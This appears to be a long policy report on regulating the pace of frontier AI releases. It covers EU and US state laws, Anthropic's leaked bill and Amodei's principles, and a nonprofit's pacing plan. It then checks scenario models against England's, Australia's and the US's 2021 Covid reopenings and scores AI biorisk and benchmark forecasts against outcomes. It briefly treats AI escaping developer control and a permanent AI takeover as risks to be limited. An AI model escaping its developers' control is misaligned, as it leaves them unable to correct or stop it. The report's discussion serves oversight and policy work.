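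The developer reassesses risk with lighter tests at points it has chosen beforehand, which may be based on time, the amount of training or the number of users. It reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. It also sends the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. The Code lists staged access as a possible safeguard, for example by starting with vetted users and admitting more as monitoring results come in.

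Under this approach, the developer chooses the tiers, the margin and the amount of risk it will accept, so two companies can both comply while accepting very different levels of danger. But once the margin is written down, a regulator can ask the company to justify it. The Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that none of the American state laws below provides.

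### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closely modelled on it. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the act into line with California's law.

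| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | Required for each systemic risk | Not required |
| Risk tiers | Measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached | The developer explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, and may use several tiers |
| Safety margin | Required, but the developer chooses its size | Not required |
| Estimate of when a tier will be reached | Required, with assumptions | Not required |
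| Reassessment | Framework at least yearly, reports on the strongest models at least every six months | Framework at least yearly |

The New York and California laws differ mainly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes both laws and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported.

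Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He sees this as a sign that companies can submit one document to satisfy the law and use another to make their real decisions. There may be an innocent reason for the separation, since lawyers and engineers need different documents, but if the two set different thresholds, the state can enforce only those in the compliance framework.

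### Anthropic's leaked bill

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress. Anthropic circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if several conditions held at once:

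- the danger is foreseeable and imminent;
- it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have a model suspended, and it would first have to persuade a federal court. Critics complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, considered the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act for this reason and because it let evaluators certify themselves without meeting any standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, expected such evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

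The invented model shows how narrow the conditions could be. In Scenario C, its release adds $1.3 billion of harm a year, through 65 extra attacks that cost about $20 million each. The draft's figures mirror those in California's law, which counts the damage from a single incident. If the draft does the same, the government could not block the model, even though the total harm would exceed $1 billion. The imminence requirement would also make it harder to block an unprecedented system, because the best evidence that people are about to misuse it is likely to appear after release.

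A reasonable argument for involving a court is that a judge would make officials present evidence. The June restrictions showed that officials can suspend a product and restore it without publishing a standard. But lawmakers could require a hearing without requiring proof that a catastrophe is imminent. For instance, they could let an agency suspend a model for two weeks and make it go to court only for a longer suspension.

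The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite this part because the wording was "not precise enough".

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks later, Amodei proposed legislation that would go much further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, names its five principles, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes what each would require:

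1. Developers assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they authorize, test and audit the models. Authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable, following a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to that of an employee.
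4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Authorities can block training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards.

The fifth principle would turn the if-then commitment into law, with a public authority setting the thresholds that developers now set for themselves. Lotz has not proposed specific capability levels. The principle reverses the central rule of the leaked draft, because a missing safeguard would be enough to stop a model even if no catastrophe were imminent. The proposal also reverses the draft's position on the states. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with that law.

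Bullock agreed with many of these ideas but doubted that Anthropic would support them in practice. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the only federal bill the company had backed did none of what the essay describes. Amodei has promised to make passing the principles one of his top priorities. Lawmakers could test that promise by writing the principles into a bill and asking Anthropic to endorse it, as Bullock suggested.

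Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but worries that a company could easily evade them. He notes that the major developers already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test adds little unless somebody has the power to act on the results. That makes the blocking powers in the second and fifth principles more important than the reports.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. They have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and he believes developers can build them safely.

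### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models how AI might develop, wants rules for the pace of development itself. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options, roughly in order of difficulty.

The simplest option is to temporarily pause improvements to the strongest models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring developers to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models.

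The second option allows some development but limits the computing power available for it. For example, a company might have to devote 70 per cent of its computing power to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so the company would have to publish the results of its safety research and most of the code. It would then gain little by disguising ordinary research as safety work, because its competitors could read it. The plan recommends starting with about 5 per cent for safety research and raising the share if the rule works.

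The third option would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a much stricter form of Amodei's waiting period. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests that waiting period in the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress.

The last option, which the plan considers best if governments can carry it out well, is a direct limit on risk. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger each company's work poses to humanity over a given period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit. Unlike a limit on computing power, this would reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaves.

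The plan's illustrative limit is about 1 per cent per company per month. It assumes three companies and a critical period of about 18 months at full speed, and aims to reduce the chance of a permanent AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent. If the monthly risks are independent, the total is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

because three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. But the purpose of pacing is to make the period longer. If it lasted 36 months and each company used its full allowance, the same limit would permit a total risk of about 66 per cent. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as development slows, or the law needs a separate limit on the total.

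The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are harder to abuse because they apply equally to everyone. In a separate essay, two of the project's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, make the stronger claim that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. If they are right, the risk limit would produce precise but untrustworthy numbers, and the simpler options would be safer even though they waste more.

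### Regulatory capture and foreign competition

Critics with very different politics fear that AI companies will control the rules meant for them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column on a conservative website, argues that the likely evaluators are too close to Anthropic to be independent, and that the rules would protect established American companies from competitors. Westover and Sheffield worry that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval.

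Part of the dispute concerns who would have to comply. A critic quoted by Hot Air objects that Anthropic's sample legislation covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about 1 per cent of what today's strongest models use. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, which covers far fewer models. But Anthropic's June framework, which also used 10²⁵, applied only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending, according to The Decoder. Whether the rules would burden small companies depends on whether the legislation keeps this financial test.

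The concern about evaluators is harder to dismiss, because few people outside the industry have the necessary skills. Anthropic's leaked draft would let a developer pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators and paying them from a fee on all developers. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would have the expertise, but companies would be regulating one another. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new expert agency.

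InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger that China will catch up. American legislation would not bind Chinese developers, and Hot Air cites an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, scores only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. One index is weak evidence, and a similar overall score need not mean similar skill at cyberattacks.

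Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, ending Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and protecting American models from theft and distillation. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer ideas to steal. This is plausible while those companies depend on American work, but less so as they catch up.

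The competition argument is strongest against limits on training, which can make American companies lose their lead. A rule that only stages public access costs them revenue but lets them keep developing better models. However, such a rule achieves less if a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model with the same dangerous skill.

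## Checking scenario models against the pandemic reopenings of 2021

Hardly any scenario models of AI releases are old enough to compare with events, but those from the Covid-19 pandemic are. In 2021, governments that had closed schools, shops and borders had to decide how quickly to reopen them. Nobody had lifted such restrictions during a mass vaccination campaign against a new virus, so there were no past cases to forecast from. Modellers projected outcomes under different assumptions, governments reopened in stages, and hospitals recorded how many patients they admitted.

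### England's roadmap

In February 2021 the UK government published a four-step roadmap for England. Schools reopened on 8 March, shops and outdoor hospitality on 12 April, and indoor hospitality on 17 May. The last legal limits on social contact were due to end on 21 June at the earliest. The government left at least five weeks between steps, four for the effects to appear in the data and one to give people notice.

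*Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England* lists four tests that the government applied before each step. The tests required that the vaccination programme was going well, vaccines were keeping people out of hospital, the National Health Service was not at risk of being overwhelmed, and new variants had not changed the assessment of risk. Failing any of these could delay a step, but none included a number, so they were not thresholds an outsider could check.

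Three university teams, from Warwick, Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, supplied most of the projections. A government advisory group called SPI-M-O compared and summarized them. Data from a Monday or Tuesday went through two committees to ministers, who announced their decision the following Monday. The decision took effect a week later, when the newest data behind it were about two weeks old.

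In June the five-week gap proved too short. SPI-M-O had to report on the last step only three weeks after indoor hospitality reopened. By then Delta, a more contagious variant, had become dominant, and the modellers could not tell how much of the growth in infections came from the reopening rather than the variant.

### Projections for the last step

SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), dated 9 June, concluded that lifting the remaining limits on 21 June would cause a large new wave of hospital admissions, which could be considerably smaller or larger than earlier waves. In the Warwick model, the peak was three times as high with cautious assumptions about the vaccines as with optimistic ones. Raising or lowering Delta's assumed transmission by 20 per cent made a fivefold difference. SPI-M-O could not say with confidence whether hospitals would cope.

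It was much more definite about the effect of waiting. A four-week delay would lower the peak by about a third to a half, because more people would be vaccinated and the school holidays would be closer. The proportional reduction was similar whether the vaccines worked well or badly. The delay would also give researchers time to measure how well vaccines protected against Delta. The government moved the last step to 19 July.

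The advisers did not know how large the wave would be, but a delay made it smaller under every set of assumptions they tried.

By July the evidence on vaccines was close to the optimistic assumptions. The main unknown was how quickly people would return to their old habits, so the University of Warwick's *Road Map Scenarios and Sensitivity* (2021) projected hospital admissions for seven possibilities. Admissions would peak at 668 a day (range 530 to 951) with the slowest return and at 2,490 a day (range 1,270 to 4,760) with an abrupt one. Admissions were about 400 a day when the government's main scientific advisers met on 7 July, according to the minutes of the *Ninety-third SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021). The advisers concluded that admissions would probably reach at least 1,000 a day, according to a summary in HFMA's *Covid reader*.

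Infections then fell in mid-July, which the modellers had not expected. The news site UnHerd (2024), reporting on a paper in *Global Epidemiology*, puts the peak at about 1,000 admissions a day, towards the lower end of the Warwick scenarios' range. But admissions stayed high for about four months, whereas several scenarios had projected that they would rise and fall in a single wave.

UnHerd's report criticizes the advisers for giving a range of 100 to 10,000 hospital admissions a day. The report wrongly treats the range as a forecast, but its complaint about the width is fair. Almost any outcome would have fallen within the range, and a hospital manager cannot plan for both ends.

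The advisers' guidance on when to act was more useful. In SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) of 7 July, they pointed out that people infected today reach hospital two or three weeks later, so admissions would keep growing for that long whatever the government did. They expected admissions to double in that time, and therefore advised putting emergency plans into effect at half the level that hospitals could not sustain. More generally, if *L* is that level, *g* the daily growth rate and *d* the delay in days, the plans should start at

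*L* ÷ (1 + *g*)ᵈ

With growth of 5 per cent a day and a delay of 14 days, this is almost exactly half of *L*. SPI-M-O estimated daily growth at 3 to 7 per cent. At 7 per cent and a delay of three weeks, admissions would more than quadruple, so the plans would have to start at about a quarter of *L*. The advisers also admitted that they did not know *L*, so nobody could calculate when the plans should start.

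### Good projections from wrong assumptions

Keeling, Dyson and colleagues at Warwick later checked their own work in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (2022). They found that admissions up to September 2021 generally fell within the projections' 95 per cent ranges. They also re-examined their assumptions. The table covers the five sets of projections made before the last step.

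| Date in 2021 | Assumptions that raised projected admissions | Assumptions that lowered them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Vaccines protect less, and people are less cautious, than turned out to be the case | No Delta, and faster vaccination than England achieved | Admissions within a very wide range |
| 29 March | People are less cautious | No Delta | One version matches admissions closely until late July |
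| 4 May | People are less cautious | No Delta | Too low |
| 8 June | Vaccines protect less, and people are less cautious | None identified | Main version too high, optimistic version close |
| 6 July | No scenario includes the sudden changes in behaviour of June and July | The same omission | Admissions mostly within the combined range |

The March projection closely matched what happened, but only because two errors happened to cancel out. It left out the variant that caused the summer wave, and it assumed that people would resume their social lives faster than they did. SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) for that step had stated that the modelling left out new variants able to escape vaccines. Anyone who judged the model only by its curve would have trusted it too much in May, when almost the same errors no longer cancelled out and the projection was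 too low.

Behaviour was hard to predict throughout. The early models assumed that people would change their habits on the day the law changed, but they changed them gradually. In June and July, crowds gathered for the European football championship. Then huge numbers of people received phone alerts telling them to isolate, which the press called the "pingdemic". Keeling and colleagues say they might have foreseen some effect from the football, but not its size.

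The modellers were judging their own work when they concluded that the projections were useful to the government, and they did not attempt a rigorous statistical comparison. They also could not check the most useful result, the benefit of the four-week delay, because England reopened only once and nobody observed the wave that would have followed a reopening on 21 June. In September, SPI-M-O argued in its *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) that its July scenarios were still useful for the autumn, with a later peak. That may have been reasonable, but projections are harder to prove wrong if modellers can move the peak after the event.

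### How ministers and the press misread scenarios

The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic concluded that ministers failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios (Hallett, 2025, *Key themes, lessons and recommendations*). Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that nobody had presented the scenarios as predictions but that people often interpreted them that way.

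In the autumn of 2020, for example, the government publicly justified a second national lockdown with modellers' scenarios for a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. The lockdown was a countermeasure, so the scenarios no longer applied once it began. When the numbers stayed below those in the scenarios, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for getting their predictions wrong.

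Misunderstandings of the scenarios persisted even though SPI-M-O wrote explanatory documents for ministers, briefed journalists and lent two of its members to the government's Covid-19 taskforce. Some of the official charts were also easy to misread. SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (2021) for mid-July showed what would happen if England did not take the last step of reopening, which it was about to take. The accompanying text explained this, but a chart of future hospital admissions looks like a forecast to anyone who skips the text.

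One reason is that a minister has to make a single decision and would like a single number. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish government's advisory group, told the inquiry that governments often prefer one best prediction. Hallett recommends training decision-makers in the basic concepts of modelling. This would help, but people who know the concepts can still make a similar mistake, as the inquiry itself then did. Its executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that an earlier lockdown in March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000. After the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, the inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the word was too definitive. The full 800-page report had used more careful language, which was lost when it was condensed into a short summary.

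This suggests that projections for a release decision should state the condition in the same sentence as the number. "Admissions peak at 2,490 a day if people return abruptly to their old habits" is harder to misquote than a chart with the condition in a footnote.

### Australia's vaccination thresholds

Australia had kept infections very low by closing its borders and suppressing outbreaks, and in July 2021 its governments announced a plan to reopen in stages tied to vaccination rates. Hyde, Grafton and Kompas (2021) explain that the plan's vaccination targets for people over 16 drew on economic analysis by the Treasury and modelling led by the Doherty Institute, a research centre in Melbourne. The Doherty Institute (2021) described a staged reopening once 70 per cent, and then 80 per cent, of this group had received two doses.

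Anyone could check whether the country had reached these thresholds, which was an improvement on England's four tests. But the thresholds looked more exact than the model behind them. Jodie McVernon, who led the modelling, rejected the idea of a "magic number" at a press conference reported by Flow News 24 and said vaccination coverage was a continuum. The thresholds also left out people under 16, who make up about a fifth of Australians, so 80 per cent coverage meant only about 64 per cent of the whole population.

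The thresholds also depended on assumptions that the headline figures did not show. *Doherty Modelling Report for National Cabinet*, by McVernon, Price and colleagues, treated Australia as having a single national epidemic. Its simulated outbreaks started with 30 infections, at a time when the goal was to have none. The Grattan Institute's *The Doherty modelling suggests the Government’s COVID reopening plan is reckless* objected that governments, not the modellers, had written the plan. In Grattan's view, governments were weakening contact tracing and lockdowns at a vaccination level where the modelling suggested both would still be important. If Grattan was right, governments had adopted the threshold without the safeguards it depended on.

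The starting assumptions soon proved wrong. By September, large outbreaks in New South Wales and Victoria meant some states were reporting far more than 30 infections every day. A contact-tracing team that can contain 30 cases may be overwhelmed by thousands. National Cabinet's modellers therefore had to check whether it still made sense to move to the next phases at 70 and 80 per cent vaccination coverage when infection was already established, as the Doherty Institute (2021) announced on 18 September.

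The thresholds remained the reference points, but the advice around them changed. The Doherty Institute's *Doherty modelling update provides the goalposts, but local insights will determine play* (2021) explains that the new work examined higher case numbers, which restrictions to use between 70 and 80 per cent, and how the states differed. This was a sensible response to a failed assumption, but it would have been easier if the plan had stated from the start that the thresholds assumed few infections, and how many infections would lead governments to recalculate them.

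The Omicron variant, which began to spread worldwide at the end of 2021, exposed another weakness. The modellers had calculated the thresholds for Delta. Omicron was much better at infecting people who already had some immunity, so the same vaccination coverage gave less protection. An AI model's test score can become misleading in the same way if criminals find better ways to use the model.

### Scoring the US Scenario Modeling Hub

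The most thorough check is of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which researchers set up in December 2020. The hub asked several teams to make projections from the same scenarios. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it published 14 rounds, each with four to nine teams, totaling nearly 1.8 million national and state projections. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) compares these projections with actual cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

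In nearly every round, the Hub chose two uncertain quantities and gave each a high and a low value, which made four scenarios. For example, vaccination might reach 70 or 80 per cent, and a new variant might spread slightly or much faster than the old one. The Hub aimed for the true value to fall between the two, and it did for 14 of the 19 quantities that the researchers could check.

New variants caused more serious problems. In half of the rounds, a variant the scenarios had not included became dominant and made the remaining projections irrelevant. This happened an average of 22 weeks into the projections, with a median of 16. The teams also needed an average of five weeks to turn a set of scenarios into published results, which used up some of that time. Omicron arrived before one round was ready, and the Hub never released that round.

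#### Separating a wrong scenario from a wrong model

A projection can miss because its assumptions did not come true, or because the model draws the wrong conclusions from correct assumptions. The researchers separated these causes in three steps:

1. They removed all the weeks after an unforeseen variant accounted for at least half of US infections. This excluded 79 of 400 weeks.
2. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario with data on vaccination and variants, and kept the one or two closest to what had happened. This left 31 per cent of the original combinations of scenario and week.
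3. They scored the projections only on those combinations, where most of the remaining error should come from the models.

The simplest score is coverage. If a model's 95 per cent ranges are honest, they should contain the true figure 95 per cent of the time. But a model could achieve perfect coverage with absurdly wide ranges, so the researchers also used a score that penalizes width. For a 95 per cent range, it is

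score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the truth lies outside it

and lower is better. The 40 comes from dividing 2 by the 5 per cent of cases that the range may miss. The full version, called the weighted interval score, combines ranges of several widths with the error of the central estimate.

We can illustrate this with the English projections by assuming that admissions peaked at exactly 1,000 a day and treating each range as a 95 per cent range.

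| Projection | Range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow return to old habits | 530–951 | 421 | 1,960 | 2,381 |
| The range that critics called vague | 100–10,000 | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Abrupt return to old habits | 1,270–4,760 | 3,490 | 10,800 | 14,290 |

The vague range contains the actual outcome but still gets a poor score. The projection that assumed an abrupt return to old habits gets the worst score, but this is not evidence against the Warwick model, because no such return happened. The second step of the Hub's method would have removed that scenario before scoring.

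#### How the models performed

Even after this filtering, the ranges from single models were far too narrow. A typical model's 95 per cent ranges contained the true number of hospital admissions only 42 per cent of the time. The ranges from the Hub's combined projection, or ensemble, were still too narrow but much better, containing the true number 80 per cent of the time for admissions and 79 per cent for cases. The ensemble ranked in the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons, and no individual model was as reliable.

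The way the Hub combined the models probably helped. It dropped the most extreme values and averaged the teams' probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. If one team projects 100 to 200 admissions and another projects 900 to 1,000, averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities open, while averaging the ends gives 500 to 600, which neither team believes. A single team's range usually reflects uncertainty about the numbers in its model but not the chance that the model itself is wrong, which disagreement between teams partly reveals.

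The ensemble also did 39 per cent better on admissions than assuming they would stay at their current level. It did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which used newer data. It was poor at predicting turning points, and identified only 24 per cent of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths were rising, when hospitals most need a warning.

The projections of the Delta wave are the best example of a wrong model. The scenarios included a realistic value for how fast Delta spread, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people had relaxed after a quiet early summer. The projections were still useful because they showed that infections would probably rise again. The teams did much better with Omicron once they could build scenarios from data from South Africa, where the variant had already spread.

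The researchers who ran the Hub also wrote the evaluation, and they chose the closest scenarios after seeing what happened, which favours their projections over forecasts. In 43 per cent of comparisons, the scenarios they judged most realistic did not produce the best results, so some projections were accurate despite less realistic assumptions. They suggest a stricter test, in which teams rerun their old models with the assumptions that came true. If the new results match events, the original errors came from the scenarios rather than the models.

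They also did not evaluate how well the models compared policies. The Hub's projections helped officials decide in 2022 to recommend boosters for a wide range of ages. For that decision, the difference between the scenarios with and without boosters mattered more than the accuracy of either one, and that difference is hard to check, as it was in England.

### What carries over to AI releases

Pandemic modellers had several advantages that AI developers lack. They had a well-tested theory of how infections today lead to infections next week. Hospitals counted admissions every day, so modellers could see errors in their projections within weeks. The delay between infection and admission was also known, so SPI-M-O could work out when to act. AI developers have no comparable theory of how many criminals will use a new model. Victims may not report attacks, and developers have taken months to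 find incidents in their own records.

It would be rash to expect a single AI scenario model to have more reliable ranges than the pandemic models did, though its errors may compound less. Infections multiply, so a small error in their growth rate becomes a large error in the number of infections after two months. If the harm from an AI system equals the number of attempts times the success rate times the damage per success, a 10 per cent error in the number of attempts causes only a 10 per cent error in the estimated harm. But if attackers copy successful methods from each other, attacks can spread like an infection, and errors can compound in the same way.

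The Hub's use of several teams is easy to adopt. A developer or regulator could give three independent groups the same scenarios and publish all the results, including the disagreements.

AI projections also need an expiry date. A new variant could make pandemic projections useless within months. For AI, the equivalent might be a rival publishing the weights of a similar model, or somebody discovering an easy way around the safeguards. If a release stage lasts six months, the scenarios that justified it may be out of date before it ends. The developer should therefore include such events among its review triggers.

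English modellers wrongly expected people to change their behaviour the day the rules changed. An AI modeller could make the same mistake by assuming that criminals will make full use of a new model from its first day. If criminals need months to learn how to use it, low misuse in the first stage is weak evidence of safety. Modellers should include a scenario in which misuse starts slowly and then grows.

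To learn from a failed projection, the developer has to record its assumptions as numbers it can check later, such as how many groups attack, how often they attack, and how often they succeed. After the stage, it can rerun the old model with the observed numbers, as the Hub's researchers recommend. A projection of total harm alone would not show which assumption was wrong, or whether two errors had cancelled out.

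AI developers can also run a test that was not available to England. To directly check a projection about the effect of wider access, a developer could choose at random which applicants get a new function now and which get it three months later, then compare misuse in the two groups. The test would work best for fairly common kinds of misuse that the developer can trace to an account, because a rare catastrophe would probably not occur in either group.

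## Checking AI risk models and capability predictions against events

No published study appears to have compared an AI scenario model's projections with the harm that followed. SaferAI's nine cyber risk models (Murray et al.), which convert benchmark scores into expected losses, would be the easiest to check. A researcher could enter the scores of the AI systems available to criminals in 2026 and compare the projected losses with those that police and insurers recorded that year. The crime data is poor, so the test would be rough, but it might still expose a projection that is ten times too high.

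*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a rarer danger, using historical cases and expert estimates to project the yearly chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic. That chance might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a study of attack operations also found a significant effect. This is equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave similar median figures, though all were very uncertain. Their agreement does not test the model against events, because they had no record of such attacks to go by either.

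However, researchers have tested some of the predictions that AI risk models rely on, mostly those about what AI systems and their users will be able to do.

### Expert estimates of biological risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change under various conditions. The table gives the median expert's estimates from FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

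| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None specified | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about solving problems in laboratory experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but developers protect their models and DNA suppliers must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

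According to these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk. One of the safeguards is keeping the weights private, so a developer that had already published its weights could not use the full set.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. FRI then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Most participants' forecasts were therefore about five years or more too late. The median expert had associated this ability with a fivefold increase in risk.

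Although the error about timing doesn't show whether the fivefold increase was right, a later FRI survey gives some reason to doubt it. In the second half of 2025, after o3 had met the condition, FRI asked a group with a different makeup about the risk in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3 per cent, though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second group may have expected safeguards to work, or may not have known about o3's result. Still, a developer should be cautious about basing a threshold on a conditional estimate that forecasters may not apply once the condition is met.

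### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

FRI's second survey also asked people to predict the result of an experiment. The experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps needed to make a virus. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute if safeguards failed. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

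On the main outcome, completing the three core tasks, four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of them kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

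In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these results with the predictions of 77 people.

| Median prediction for the three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

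The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was. If 27 per cent of the AI group had succeeded, about 21 people would have completed it instead of four. A scenario model that assumed a 27 per cent chance of completing this work would overestimate the harm by a factor of about five, even if all its other figures were right.

The trial is less conclusive about uplift. The forecasters' two median predictions imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. On the main outcome, the trial's 95 per cent range for this ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both 2.25 and 1, meaning no effect. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

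The study does show that a model can score highly on a test without being much practical help. The participants could use o3, which had matched the virologists, yet most failed. Hong and colleagues suggest that tests written by experts overestimate how useful a model is to beginners, who may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often made mistakes in a task that required analysing DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

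Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial is not a worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes and be easier for beginners to use. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. An attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and might already be a trained biologist. But the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

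After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The forecasters also predicted that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent with 2030 models. No such repeat appears to have been published. A repeat would be worth the expense because the forecasters have already recorded how a different result would change their estimates. If 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7 per cent.

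### Predictions of test scores and risk ratings

Predictions of AI test scores in 2025 were more often too low, unlike the forecasts of what beginners could do with AI, which were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's predictions for the end of that year with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
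| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | AI research tasks, where 1 is the score of human experts | 1.1 | 1.13 |

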